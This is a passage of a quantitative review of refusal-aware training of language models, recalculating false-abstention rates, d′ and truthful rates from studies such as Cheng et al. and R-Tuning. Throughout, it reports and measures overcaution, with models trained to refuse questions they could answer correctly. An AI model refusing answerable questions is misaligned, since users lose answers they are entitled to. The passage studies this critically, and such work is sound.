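Later papers sometimes describe the loss from this training with a different pair of numbers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) write in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. The second figure in each pair is the share of questions that the trained model answered correctly in one greedy reply, but the first is the share that the untrained model answered correctly in all ten random samples. The first figure therefore usually leaves out a question that the untrained model gets right nine times in ten, though such a question would normally count toward its accuracy.

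The label shares are easy to mistake for the untrained model's results because Cheng and colleagues print them in the top row of their table, above the results for each method. They also describe 45.05% as an upper bound on the share of correct answers. That would hold only if the model never correctly answered a question labeled unknown, and after supervised training it did so on at least 2.76% of the test questions.

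The 16.5-point difference is therefore neither the fall in accuracy nor the rate of false abstentions, which is 19.24 points. If Yang and colleagues' 69.07% is near the right starting point, accuracy fell by about 40 points, and the misquoted drop understates that loss by more than half.

Wrong answers also fell, from about 31% of replies to 6%. From a starting accuracy of 69.07%, the training therefore removed 25 percentage points of wrong answers and 40 points of right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the starting accuracy and on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If the model had started at 60% accuracy and ended with the same shares of right and wrong answers, the training would have removed 34 points of wrong answers and 31 of right ones.

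One comparison in the study uses the same test, marking and greedy decoding for both models. The untrained model, when instructed to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, answered 37.36% of the questions correctly. The supervised model answered 8.8 points fewer correctly, while refusals of unknown questions rose from 29.58% to 46.19% of the test. The drop in correct answers is the loss from training on top of the loss from the instruction alone, which is considerable for a model of this size.

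*Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Fang and Tang, 2025) separates correctness from confidence, which resolves the confusion. It sorts what a model knows into six categories, from highly confident correct answers to confident misconceptions. The 45.05% is roughly the size of the most confident correct category, while ordinary accuracy also includes right answers that the model gives less reliably.

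On Natural Questions, which the model was not trained on, the published figures don't separate refusals of known questions from wrong answers, so the false-abstention rate can't be calculated. Known questions made up 24.65% of all questions, and the model answered at most 15.93% of all questions correctly, so it refused or got wrong at least 35% of the known ones. It refused 71.7% of unknown questions, a lower share than on TriviaQA. Its truthful rate was 69.92%, below the 75.35% that a model would score by refusing every question.

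A third test set, ALCUNA, consists of questions about invented entities. The trained model refused 98.01% of the 8,857 questions that Cheng and colleagues used, while the untrained model refused 91.67% with the prompt alone. No model can know the answers, so no refusal on this test can be false, and a model could reach 100% by refusing everything.

### Moving the threshold from one in ten to ten in ten

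Cheng and colleagues varied the labelling rule, repeating the supervised training with thresholds from 0.1, where one correct sample in ten is enough to label a question as known, to 1.0, where all ten must be correct. At higher thresholds, more of the training targets were refusals, and the trained models answered fewer questions correctly and refused more unknown ones.

With a threshold of 0.1, a question is more likely than not to count as known if the model's chance of answering it correctly on each attempt exceeds about 7%. That chance must exceed about 45% with a threshold of 0.5, and about 93% with a threshold of 1.0.

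These cut-offs imply very different levels of harm from a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer does harm c, then answering is better than abstaining when the probability of being right is greater than c / (1 + c). A cut-off of 93% suits a user who considers a wrong answer about fourteen times as bad as a right answer is good. A cut-off of 7% suits someone who hardly minds wrong answers. Neither suits most people asking trivia questions, though the 93% cut-off might suit a medical or legal setting.

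Cheng and colleagues report that the truthful rate rises steadily with the threshold, and conclude that a high threshold helps the model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. The conclusion doesn't follow, because changing the threshold also relabels the test questions, which alone can raise the truthful rate, even for a model that refuses everything.

The reported F1 scores have the same weakness, since an F1 score for refusals tends to rise when unknown questions become more common. At the strictest threshold, the supervised model's F1 score for refusals works out to 76.7%, while refusing every question would give 70.9%. Showing that the threshold affects how well a model distinguishes known from unknown questions would require training at several thresholds and scoring all the models against one fixed set of labels.

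The effect on the model's readiness to refuse is easier to accept, since the model is imitating training data with a larger share of refusals. The ten-in-ten rule produces a large share outside trivia too. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) applied the rule to LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images. On the MMBench test, 2,292 questions counted as unknown and 2,085 as known. Training data built from that split without rebalancing would have refusals as the target for 52% of the questions.

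### Labels from another model

Cheng and colleagues built a separate set of labels for each model so that the model would learn to refuse based on whether it can answer a question, rather than on the type of question. To test whether using a model's own labels matters, they trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from the replies of two other 7B chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Baichuan2-7B-chat. They scored the results against Llama's own labels, as before.

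The share of test questions that the model knew but refused rose from 19.24% to 27.68% with Mistral's labels and to 36.37% with Baichuan's. The false-abstention rates below are these shares divided by the 45.05% of test questions that the model knew. The d′ values and the accuracy on answered questions are also calculated from the published shares.

| Source of the training labels | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused | Accuracy on answered questions | d′ | Truthful rate |
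|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat (its own) | 42.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 1.18 | 74.75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 61.4% | 92.2% | 84.7% | 1.13 | 69.00% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 80.7% | 96.6% | 83.8% | 0.95 | 61.92% |

With Baichuan's labels, the model refused four out of five questions that it had answered correctly every time. It answered 10.6% of the test, compared with 34.6% when it learned from its own labels, and the answers it still gave were hardly more accurate. A model that withheld its least certain answers first should have become noticeably more accurate as it answered fewer questions. Of the extra replies that it gave up, about 82% would have been right, the same proportion as among the replies of the model trained on its own labels. (This assumes that the questions it still answered were among those the other model answered.)

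However, the Mistral and Baichuan labels both come from other models and contain more refusals, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the model's greater caution to the extra refusals. They conclude that a model needs its own labels, but Llama labels with as many refusals might have raised the false-abstention rate almost as much. The fall in d′ is a better sign of harm from mismatched labels, and it is very small with Mistral's labels.

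That small drop suggests that much of what the model learns isn't specific to it. Models of similar size trained on similar text tend to miss the same obscure questions, so Mistral's labels are a fair guide to what Llama doesn't know. The model could do quite well by learning to recognize obscure questions, which is the kind of shortcut that model-specific labels were supposed to prevent. A proper test would compare labels from different models while holding the share of refusals equal. OpenMOSS has released label sets for all three models, so the comparison would need no new sampling.

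Even labels made by testing the model itself describe only what it knew before training. *I Don't Know* (2024) avoids fixed labels by adding a special "I don't know" token to the model's vocabulary and continuing its pretraining. Whenever the model fails to predict the right next token, the training objective moves part of the target probability to the new token, so the signal to express uncertainty comes from the model's current errors.

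### Larger models and the choice of checkpoint

Larger models refused fewer of the questions they knew. Cheng and colleagues repeated the supervised training on the 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2-chat, with new labels for each, and reported the outcomes as shares of all questions.

| Model | Known and refused | Unknown and refused | Wrong | Truthful rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
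| 7B | 19.24% | 46.19% | 6.00% | 74.75% | 42.7% |
| 13B | 17.45% | 41.43% | 7.20% | 75.35% | 30% to 39% |
| 70B | 10.78% | 22.68% | 8.66% | 80.55% | 14% to 24% |

The last column gives ranges for the larger models because their false-abstention rates depend on how many questions each one knew. The share of known questions is at least 45.05%, since Cheng and colleagues report that larger models have more known questions. It is at most what remains after subtracting the unknown questions that the model refused, which is 77.32% for the 70B model. The 70B model refused 10.78% of all questions despite knowing the answer, and dividing that by each limit gives a false-abstention rate between 14% and 24%. The ranges for different models don't overlap, so the rate falls with size.

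Cheng and colleagues also conclude from the truthful rate that larger models are better at distinguishing what they know. But a model that answers every question has a truthful rate equal to its accuracy, and larger models are more accurate to begin with. Yang and colleagues measured the 70B model's accuracy on TriviaQA at 84.55% before refusal training, which is higher than the 80.55% truthful rate Cheng and colleagues report after it. The two studies may mark answers differently, so the 70B model's truthful rate may not have fallen, but these figures show no gain. The same comparison gives a gain of 5.7 points for the 7B model and 1.6 for the 13B.

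Comparing the 70B model's d′ with the 7B model's requires knowing what share of the questions the 70B model knew. If it knew 60%, its d′ would be about 1.1, no better than the 7B model's, but at 70% it would be about 1.7, a large improvement. The released labels include a set for the 70B model, so this share could be calculated.

The 70B result also depends on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, Cheng and colleagues kept. For the 7B model, they saved a checkpoint after each pass over the data and kept the one that did best on the validation questions. For the 70B model, they kept the last checkpoint because, as they explain in an appendix, the one with the lowest validation loss wrongly refused many known questions. They suspect that Meta's earlier safety and helpfulness training caused this.

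The loss may be part of the cause. It measures how little probability the model assigns to the target replies, averaged over their tokens. Every refusal uses the same sentence, so the model predicts the rest with near certainty after the first few words, and the average barely reflects whether refusing was right. A model can therefore lower its validation loss without getting better at deciding when to refuse.

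This makes the table's comparison between model sizes less reliable than it appears. The 70B model's false-abstention rate comes from a checkpoint the researchers chose after seeing that another refused too much. They made no such correction for the 7B model, whose last checkpoint might also have refused fewer known questions.

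## Supervised and preference-based training compared on the same data

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only the reply it should give. It led Llama-2-7b-chat to refuse 42.7% of the questions it knew, and none of the training examples showed "I don't know" as the wrong reply to a question. Preference-based training gives the model two replies to the same question and marks one as better, so for a known question the worse reply can be the refusal. Cheng and colleagues compared several preference-based methods with supervised fine-tuning, using the same TriviaQA labels and test questions.

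### How DPO learns from pairs

Their main preference method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which they carried out in four steps.

1. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on half of the "I don't know" dataset in the ordinary supervised way. This warm-up taught the model the refusal sentence.
2. They drew several random replies from the warm-up model to each question in the other half.
3. They turned these replies into pairs. For a known question, a correct answer beat "I don't know". For an unknown question, "I don't know" beat a wrong answer that the model had given.
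4. They trained the warm-up model on the pairs for one pass, and added a small amount of the supervised loss on the better replies.

For each pair, training tries to make the following quantity small:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, and p₀ is the probability that the warm-up model assigns to the same reply. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Cheng and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the ratios.

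Suppose the warm-up model gives the right answer to a known question a probability of 20% and the refusal 60%. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the right answer's probability to 40% and halves the refusal's to 30%, the right answer becomes more likely than the refusal, the bracket rises to 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.626.

The loss would be the same if the right answer fell to 10% and the refusal to 7.5%, because only the ratios matter. The other 82.5% of the probability would then go to replies outside the pair. This may be why some of Cheng and colleagues' DPO models had trouble reproducing the refusal sentence. The added supervised loss, weighted by 0.01, counters this by directly raising the probability of the better reply.

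### The other methods

Best-of-ten sampling also starts from a model warmed up on half the data. Cheng and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model, which scores replies. At test time the warm-up model writes ten replies to each question, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This takes about ten times the computation of writing a single reply.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead uses the same reward model during training. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring replies more probable while limiting the size of each update.

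Cheng and colleagues group hindsight instruction relabeling with the preference methods, but it uses the ordinary supervised loss and no preference pairs. They combined ten versions of the dataset, one for each known threshold from 0.1 to 1.0, with an eleventh in which every reply was a refusal. Each question carried an instruction stating a confidence level, which was lower for stricter thresholds, so that a user could make the trained model more or less cautious by changing the instruction.

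### Results on TriviaQA and Natural Questions

The figures in the table are percentages of all test questions. "Right refusals" are refusals of questions that the untrained model answered correctly fewer than ten times out of ten.

| Method | Correct, TriviaQA | Right refusals, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Correct, Natural Questions | Right refusals, Natural Questions | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
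|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
| Supervised | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| Best of ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 |
| Hindsight relabeling | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 15.40 | 56.90 | 72.30 |

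On TriviaQA, the DPO model's rate of correct answers is 10.7 percentage points higher than the supervised model's and its rate of right refusals is 7.6 points lower, so its truthful rate is higher. On Natural Questions, its rate of correct answers is 5.0 points higher but its rate of right refusals is 8.4 points lower, so its truthful rate is 66.51%, compared with 69.92% for the supervised model.

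The mix of questions can explain the reversal. TriviaQA has about 1.2 unknown questions for each known one, and Natural Questions has about 3.1. A model that becomes more willing to answer therefore has proportionally fewer questions to get right and more to get wrong on Natural Questions, even if it tells known from unknown equally well on both tests.

On Natural Questions, the six methods rank in the same order by truthful rate as by right refusals, and all of them have a lower truthful rate than a model that refused everything. The truthful rate there mostly measures caution, so DPO's lower score and the hindsight model's 72.30% are both weak evidence of how good those methods are.

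### How many known questions the DPO model refuses

Cheng and colleagues chart all four outcomes for the DPO model and conclude that it refuses fewer known questions than the supervised one. Their results table gives the DPO model a truthful rate of 77.89%, so false abstentions and wrong answers together make up the remaining 22.11% of the test, but the table doesn't separate the two. In principle, false abstentions could account for anywhere from none of that 22.11% to all of it, which would be 49% of the known questions.

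An assumption about the unknown questions narrows the range. The DPO model answered 16.36% of the test that was labeled unknown (54.95 − 38.59). Let c be the share of those answers that were right, and suppose that the known questions it answered all came out right, since the untrained model had got them right ten times in ten. Then:

known questions refused = 45.05 − (39.30 − 16.36c) = 5.75 + 16.36c

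The DPO model would refuse as many known questions as the supervised model did (19.24% of the test) only if c were 82%. That is implausible for questions labeled unknown, since the supervised model was right on about 31.5% of the ones it answered, under the same assumption. Values of c between 25% and 50% give the following ranges.

| | Supervised | DPO, c = 25% | DPO, c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
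| Known questions refused, share of test | 19.2% | 9.8% | 13.9% |
| False-abstention rate | 42.7% | 21.8% | 30.9% |
| Wrong answers, share of test | 6.0% | 12.3% | 8.2% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 82.6% | 76.2% | 82.8% |

DPO probably cut the false-abstention rate from 43% to between 22% and 31%, but it also added 2 to 6 percentage points of wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0, the DPO model is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 1.7, or below about 4.9 if c is near a half. For users who would set a much larger penalty, the supervised model is still the better choice.

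The released materials could replace this estimate with a count, because OpenMOSS has published the code, data and model checkpoints.

### Better judgment or more willingness to answer

The DPO model refuses fewer known questions, but it also refuses fewer unknown ones, 70.2% against 84.1%. The fall in false abstentions therefore doesn't show that it judges better what it knows. To distinguish better judgment from a general drop in refusals, the next table gives d′ for every method, which measures how well refusals separate known questions from unknown ones. The values rely on the assumption above, with the supervised model's 31.5% used for c.

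| Method | Unknown questions refused | Estimated false-abstention rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 53.8% | 35% | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 84.1% | 42.7% (measured) | 1.18 |
| DPO | 70.2% | 24% | 1.23 |
| Best of ten | 73.9% | 25% | 1.32 |
| PPO | 73.8% | 30% | 1.15 |
| Hindsight relabeling | 88.4% | 44% | 1.35 |

Every form of training more than doubles the d′ of the prompt alone. The trained models differ little, and hindsight relabeling, which uses a supervised loss, has the highest d′. DPO's d′ would be 1.31 if a quarter of its answers to unknown questions were right and 1.03 if half were, a range that includes the supervised model's 1.18.

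On this evidence, preference training mainly made the model more willing to answer. This was still useful because the supervised model had been too cautious for most uses. The preference methods gave it a more useful balance between answering and refusing, and it kept its learned ability to tell questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

The best-of-ten results hint at why this works. The reward model can only choose from the warm-up model's replies, so a score of 38.37% correct means the warm-up model wrote a right answer at least once in ten tries for at least that share of the test. The fully trained supervised model answered only 28.57% correctly with its most probable reply. In many false abstentions, then, the right answer seems to be only slightly less probable than the refusal, so a small shift in probability can reverse them.

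### What else changed between the two models

The two models differed in more than the loss function. The supervised model was trained on the whole dataset for up to ten passes, while the DPO model had the same supervised training on half the dataset, followed by DPO using the other half. Cheng and colleagues don't report how the DPO model scored after the supervised stage. If it already refused fewer known questions than the model supervised on the whole dataset, some of the improvement came from the smaller supervised dataset or the choice of checkpoint.

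The preference pairs may also have tilted the model toward answering. An unknown question can yield a pair only if the warm-up model answers it wrongly in at least one sample, and that model has just learned to refuse such questions. Known questions may therefore have supplied more than their share of the pairs, and each of those pairs favors an answer over a refusal.

The small supervised loss matters even more. Cheng and colleagues trained DPO models with five different weights on this loss, and the truthful rates on TriviaQA were as follows.

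| Known threshold | Weight 0 | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.28 | 72.39 | 72.06 | 72.31 | 72.08 |
| 1.0 | 66.14 | 77.89 | 76.68 | 75.55 | 75.72 |

At the ten-in-ten threshold, DPO without the supervised loss scores 66.14%, slightly worse than the prompt alone and 8.6 points worse than supervised tuning. With a weight of 0.01 it beats supervised tuning by 3.1 points, and with a weight of 0.5 by only 0.8. The 77.89% is also the main test result, so Cheng and colleagues apparently compared the weights on the test questions. The reported advantage is then a little flattering, though DPO stays ahead at all four non-zero weights. (The two rows use different labels, so they can't be compared with each other.)

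Some of the 11.75-point gain from adding the supervised loss may come from the scoring, which counts only a set sentence as a refusal. Without the loss, the model sometimes failed to produce that sentence, and a reworded refusal of an unknown question would count as a wrong answer and lower the truthful rate. At a threshold of 0.5, where the model reproduced the sentence accurately, adding the loss lowered the truthful rate by about 2 points.

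### Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback

*Rejection Improves Reliability*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company AISpeech, builds pairs for the same Llama-2-7b-chat model. It also samples several answers per question, but treats questions with mixed results as a separate case.

| Samples that were right | Pair in Cheng and colleagues' study (threshold 1.0) | Pair in *Rejection Improves Reliability* |
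|---|---|---|
| All | Right answer beats refusal | Right answer beats refusal |
| Some | Refusal beats wrong answer | Right answer beats wrong answer |
| None | Refusal beats wrong answer | Refusal beats wrong answer |

The second rule never rewards a refusal on a question that the model sometimes gets right. The researchers trained a reward model on ordinary helpfulness data and then on these pairs, and used PPO to train the chat model against it. They call the method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback.

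The test used the same 11,313 TriviaQA questions as Cheng and colleagues. The refusals and wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, and all figures are percentages of the test questions.

| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no system prompt | 58.9 | 2.3 | 38.8 |
| Untrained, cautious system prompt | 42.4 | 21.3 | 36.3 |
| PPO with the helpfulness reward model | 51.7 | 11.6 | 36.7 |
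| PPO with knowledge feedback | 50.1 | 31.8 | 18.1 |

The last two rows use the same algorithm and training prompts, but only one of the reward models was trained on the knowledge-based pairs. Adding these pairs halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by only 1.6 points. Greater willingness to refuse can't explain the improvement alone, because refusing at random would leave the accuracy on answered questions unchanged, and it rose from 58.5% to 73.5%.

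The loss relative to the untrained model is larger. Correct answers fell by 8.8 points, so the trained model refused or got wrong at least 15% of the questions that the untrained model had answered correctly. We can't tell from the published totals how many of these were refusals.

The 58.9% in the first row is also a better baseline for Cheng and colleagues' results than Yang and colleagues' 69.07%, because it uses the same test questions, though the two studies extract and grade answers differently. From that baseline, supervised tuning would have reduced correct answers by about 30 percentage points, and DPO by about 20.

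The paper compares its method with supervised tuning only on arithmetic, where a calculator supplies the right answers, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

| Model | Arithmetic: correct | Arithmetic: refused | Arithmetic: wrong | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: refused | GSM8K: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, cautious system prompt | 24.1 | 44.9 | 31.0 | 10.4 | 53.9 | 35.7 |
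| Supervised | 52.4 | 9.8 | 37.8 | 4.7 | 79.8 | 15.5 |
| Knowledge feedback | 31.9 | 56.2 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 42.6 | 40.4 |

On GSM8K, the supervised model refused about four in five questions. Before either kind of training, the model solved 24.6% of all the questions without a system prompt. It lost at least 81% of those correct answers after supervised tuning and at least 31% after knowledge feedback. The researchers conclude that supervised tuning makes the model overfit and become too cautious on unfamiliar questions.

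But the supervised model trained only on arithmetic, while the knowledge-feedback model also learned from 3,000 GSM8K questions, without their answers. For these questions, the researchers marked an answer as preferred over a refusal if more than half of the samples agreed, and a refusal as preferred otherwise. A supervised model could have used the same questions and agreement rule, so the results don't separate the effect of preference training from that of seeing GSM8K.

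On arithmetic, where both methods had suitable training data, the supervised model refused 9.8% of the questions, while the preference-trained model refused 56.2%. The supervised model also answered 52.4% correctly, compared with 36.1% for the untrained model without a system prompt. It had therefore become better at arithmetic, so the comparison no longer tests abstention alone.

The paper doesn't report false abstentions, but it reports a similar measure, how often the reward model scores a refusal above a right answer on questions that the chat model always gets right. On arithmetic, the final reward model did this on 11.6% of such questions, and it preferred refusing on 84.7% of the questions that the chat model always got wrong. The corresponding d′ is 2.2, up from 0.6 for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, so training with reliable labels made the reward model better at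 judging when to refuse.

On GSM8K, adding the pairs based on agreement made a reward model trained on arithmetic pairs prefer refusing more often, both on questions the language model always got right and on those it always got wrong. The rate rose from 8.4% to 29.4% on the always-right questions and from 41.6% to 64.9% on the always-wrong ones. The reward model also became worse at telling the two groups apart, with d′ falling from 1.2 to 0.9.

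In the paper's appendix, a method that samples ten answers and refuses when they disagree did better on GSM8K than knowledge feedback, which trains a model on the same agreement signal. The sampling method got 20.1% of questions right and 22.9% wrong, compared with 17.0% and 40.4% for knowledge feedback, but it needs ten times the computation per question.

### Newer comparisons with images and legal texts

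Few later studies that train a model both ways report false refusals directly. *Purging the Gray Zone* counts *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman et al., 2024) among the studies that use DPO to teach models to admit uncertainty. *The Art of Saying No* covers several reasons for declining a request, and it applies DPO to a contrast set of requests that resemble those the model should decline but deserve an answer. Refusals on such a set count as false because the requests have a fixed label as ones the model should answer.

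The closest recent repetition of Cheng and colleagues' experiment uses images. In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted the question as known if at least seven were right. They then chose questions so that about 60% of them were known.

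The study compared supervised tuning with three preference methods, each applied after a supervised stage: DPO; contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which needs no reference model; and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which builds a supervised loss into its objective. Each cell below gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, then the percentage rightly refused. The 13B test and the last test add an instruction to admit ignorance and two worked examples. The last test uses ScienceQA, a set of school science questions that the models were not trained on. Half of its questions were unknown.

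| Method | 7B, no instruction | 13B, instruction and examples | 7B, ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.8 / 1.8 | 49.6 / 19.8 | 30.3 / 25.8 |
| Supervised | 34.4 / 32.7 | 27.5 / 39.8 | 24.0 / 35.5 |
| DPO | 51.9 / 5.5 | 49.7 / 21.4 | 33.9 / 26.2 |
| CPO | 44.4 / 13.9 | 43.7 / 30.3 | 26.8 / 35.8 |
| ORPO | 45.9 / 14.1 | 42.7 / 33.9 | 28.1 / 35.7 |

In the first test, DPO undid most of what the supervised stage had taught, cutting correct refusals from 32.7% to 5.5% of the test questions. Correct answers rose above the untrained model's level. Song and colleagues write that ORPO has the highest truthful rate here, at 60.0%, but their table gives 67.1% for supervised tuning. Because 40% of the questions are unknown, a model that rarely refuses can't get a high truthful rate.

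The ScienceQA results are the best evidence that preference training can improve a model's judgment about when to refuse. Compared with supervised tuning, ORPO produced 4.1 points more correct answers and slightly more right refusals, and CPO produced 2.8 points more correct answers and 0.3 points more right refusals. A model that had only become more willing to answer would have made fewer right refusals, as the DPO model did. It produced 9.9 points more correct answers but 9.3 points fewer right refusals.

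Song and colleagues define the refusal of a known question as the "alignment tax", but they don't tabulate it. They measure how readily the model would say "I don't know" before and after ORPO. The average probability of each token in that sentence rose from about 41% to 47% on known questions and from about 45% to 53% on unknown ones. On their logarithmic scale, the rise on known questions was about 70% of the rise on unknown questions. They take the gap between known and unknown questions after training as proof that the model has internalized its knowledge boundaries. However, part of that gap existed before training, and most of the change applied to both kinds of question.

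*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), a study of legal question answering, has the most closely matched comparison of the two kinds of training. It applied supervised tuning and DPO to Ministral-8B, an open model, using the same corpus and training budget, then measured how often each resulting model assigned a higher probability to the better of two replies. Before either kind of training, Ministral-8B did so 56.8% of the time on one test set and 56.4% on the other, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

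Supervised tuning raised the scores to 60.3% and 58.3%, and DPO raised them to 72.7% and 91.7%. The researchers attribute the gap to DPO's objective, which directly increases the difference that the test measures. The result supports using DPO to build a model that ranks replies. It doesn't show how often either model would refuse a question it could answer, because neither had to write a reply.

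The size of DPO's effect on refusals also depends on the model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports tests of three models on images that lacked the evidence needed to answer. Under one test condition, supervised tuning and ORPO raised the refusal rate to between 83.9% and 94.9%. With DPO, the rate was similar on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (88.7%) but much lower on InternVL3-2B (40.4%) and InternVL3-8B (31.1%). Many of the refusals also included an answer, but excluding these mixed replies didn't change the main pattern.

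This study checked directly for false refusals on a control set of harmless questions and found none after training. Accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, also showed no change. These results are reassuring about plainly answerable questions. They aren't comparable to Cheng and colleagues' 43%, because the labels are fixed and the test concerns evidence missing from an image, which may be much easier for a model to detect than a gap in its own memory.

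## Studies that report only total accuracy, error and refusal rates

Several of the best-known studies of refusal-aware instruction tuning publish only totals, usually the shares of correct, wrong and refused replies, and not the results for each question. These totals narrow the range of possible false-abstention rates, and with one more figure they can give the exact rate. The paper that introduced the method reports that figure in its appendix.

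### R-Tuning and its two scores

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tuned three base models (models with no chat training): OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. Each model first answered every training question once. Questions where its answer matched the reference went into a "certain" set, and the rest went into an "uncertain" set.

The researchers kept the reference answer as the training target in both sets and added a question after it, asking whether the model was sure it had answered accurately from its internal knowledge. The target reply was "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. The tuned model therefore always gives an answer before adding one of these replies. If it adds "I am unsure" to a correct answer, the user still sees that answer.

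A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 expressions such as "It is not known", so a false abstention by this model withholds the answer. Later studies use the name R-Tuning for both designs. *FaithRL* (2026) appends "I am unsure" to the answer, while *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) replaces the answer.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only on the questions that a model doesn't refuse. For the main version, they also report an average-precision score. They sort all of the model's answers from most to least confident, calculate the share of answers up to and including each correct one that are correct, and average those shares. If five answers come out in the order right, right, wrong, right, wrong, the score is the average of 100%, 100% and 75%, or 91.7%.

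Average precision measures how well the model's confidence ranks its own answers. It depends only on their order, so a model that said "I am unsure" after every answer could have the same score as one that said it only after the wrong ones. It also averages over the answers that the tuned model gets right, which leaves out any it lost in training. On MMLU, LLaMA-13B had an average precision of 68.87% after R-Tuning and 51.93% after plain fine-tuning. This is good evidence of better ranking, but it doesn't measure how many known questions the model marked as unsure.

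The refusal rates in the paper come from questions that have no answer. R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of them, while the untuned models refused 2% to 28%, even when told they could refuse. Zhang and colleagues used only the unanswerable halves of their test sets, so none of these refusals can be false, as was true of Cheng and colleagues' questions about invented entities. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning aligned to a model's existing knowledge, uses both the answerable and unanswerable questions from two of the same sets, so it can measure false refusals.

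### The false-abstention rate in R-Tuning's appendix

For R-Tuning-R, the appendix gives the share of questions that the tuned model answered. It also gives the untuned model's accuracy on exactly those questions, and on the whole test. Together these determine how many known questions the tuned model refused:

false-abstention rate = 1 − (share answered × untuned accuracy on those questions) / untuned accuracy on all questions

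For example, LLaMA-13B was tested on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a person is a citizen of. Before tuning, the model answered 41.53% of the test questions correctly. After tuning, it answered only 44.00% of the test questions. The untuned model had been right on 78.51% of those, or 34.5% of the whole test. The tuned model therefore still answered 83.2% of the questions the untuned model got right and refused 16.8%.

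The table shows the same calculation for every model. A known question is one that the untuned model answered correctly in a single reply, as in Yang and colleagues' study. "New subjects" are areas of the same dataset that the training left out. The last column gives d′, which is 0 when a model refuses known and unknown questions equally often.

| Test | Model | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused | d′ |
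|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 3B | 36.2 | 37.0 | 11.9% | 80.0% | 2.0 |
| ParaRel, same subjects | 7B | 37.8 | 37.9 | 15.7% | 80.3% | 1.9 |
| ParaRel, same subjects | 13B | 41.5 | 38.3 | 16.8% | 83.8% | 1.9 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 3B | 30.2 | 18.0 | 36.8% | 68.9% | 0.8 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 7B | 34.4 | 19.5 | 48.6% | 84.2% | 1.0 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 13B | 34.5 | 23.0 | 39.7% | 85.7% | 1.3 |
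| MMLU, same subjects | 3B | 21.2 | 1.3 | 95.0% | 94.0% | −0.1 |
| MMLU, same subjects | 7B | 26.8 | 4.4 | 85.3% | 92.3% | 0.4 |
| MMLU, same subjects | 13B | 41.4 | 24.4 | 43.0% | 67.7% | 0.6 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 3B | 25.4 | 0.6 | 97.4% | 97.6% | 0.0 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 7B | 31.1 | 7.2 | 81.7% | 89.5% | 0.3 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 13B | 47.6 | 32.5 | 36.5% | 65.4% | 0.7 |

On familiar ParaRel subjects, the 7B model gave as many correct answers after tuning as before, even though it refused 15.7% of the questions it had known. Newly correct answers made up for the lost ones.

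On new subjects, every model's rate of refusing questions it can answer at least doubles. The models still refuse most questions they can't answer, which partly supports Zhang and colleagues' description of refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks.

The MMLU rates need more caution because the questions have four options, so random guessing gets 25% right. The untuned 3B model does about that well, so most of its "known" questions are lucky guesses, and the user loses little when the model refuses them. The 13B model's 43.0% also includes lucky guesses, which would make up about half of its original correct answers if it guessed on every question it didn't know.

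The rate also depends on which model's correct answers count as known. Plain fine-tuning on the reference answers, with no refusals, raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy on familiar ParaRel subjects from 41.5% to 66.5%, perhaps partly by teaching it the form of answer that the test expects. R-Tuning-R answered only 44.0% of these questions, so at least 22.5% of the questions were ones that it refused and the plainly tuned model got right. That is at least a third of the plainly tuned model's correct answers, twice the 16.8% calculated from the untuned model.

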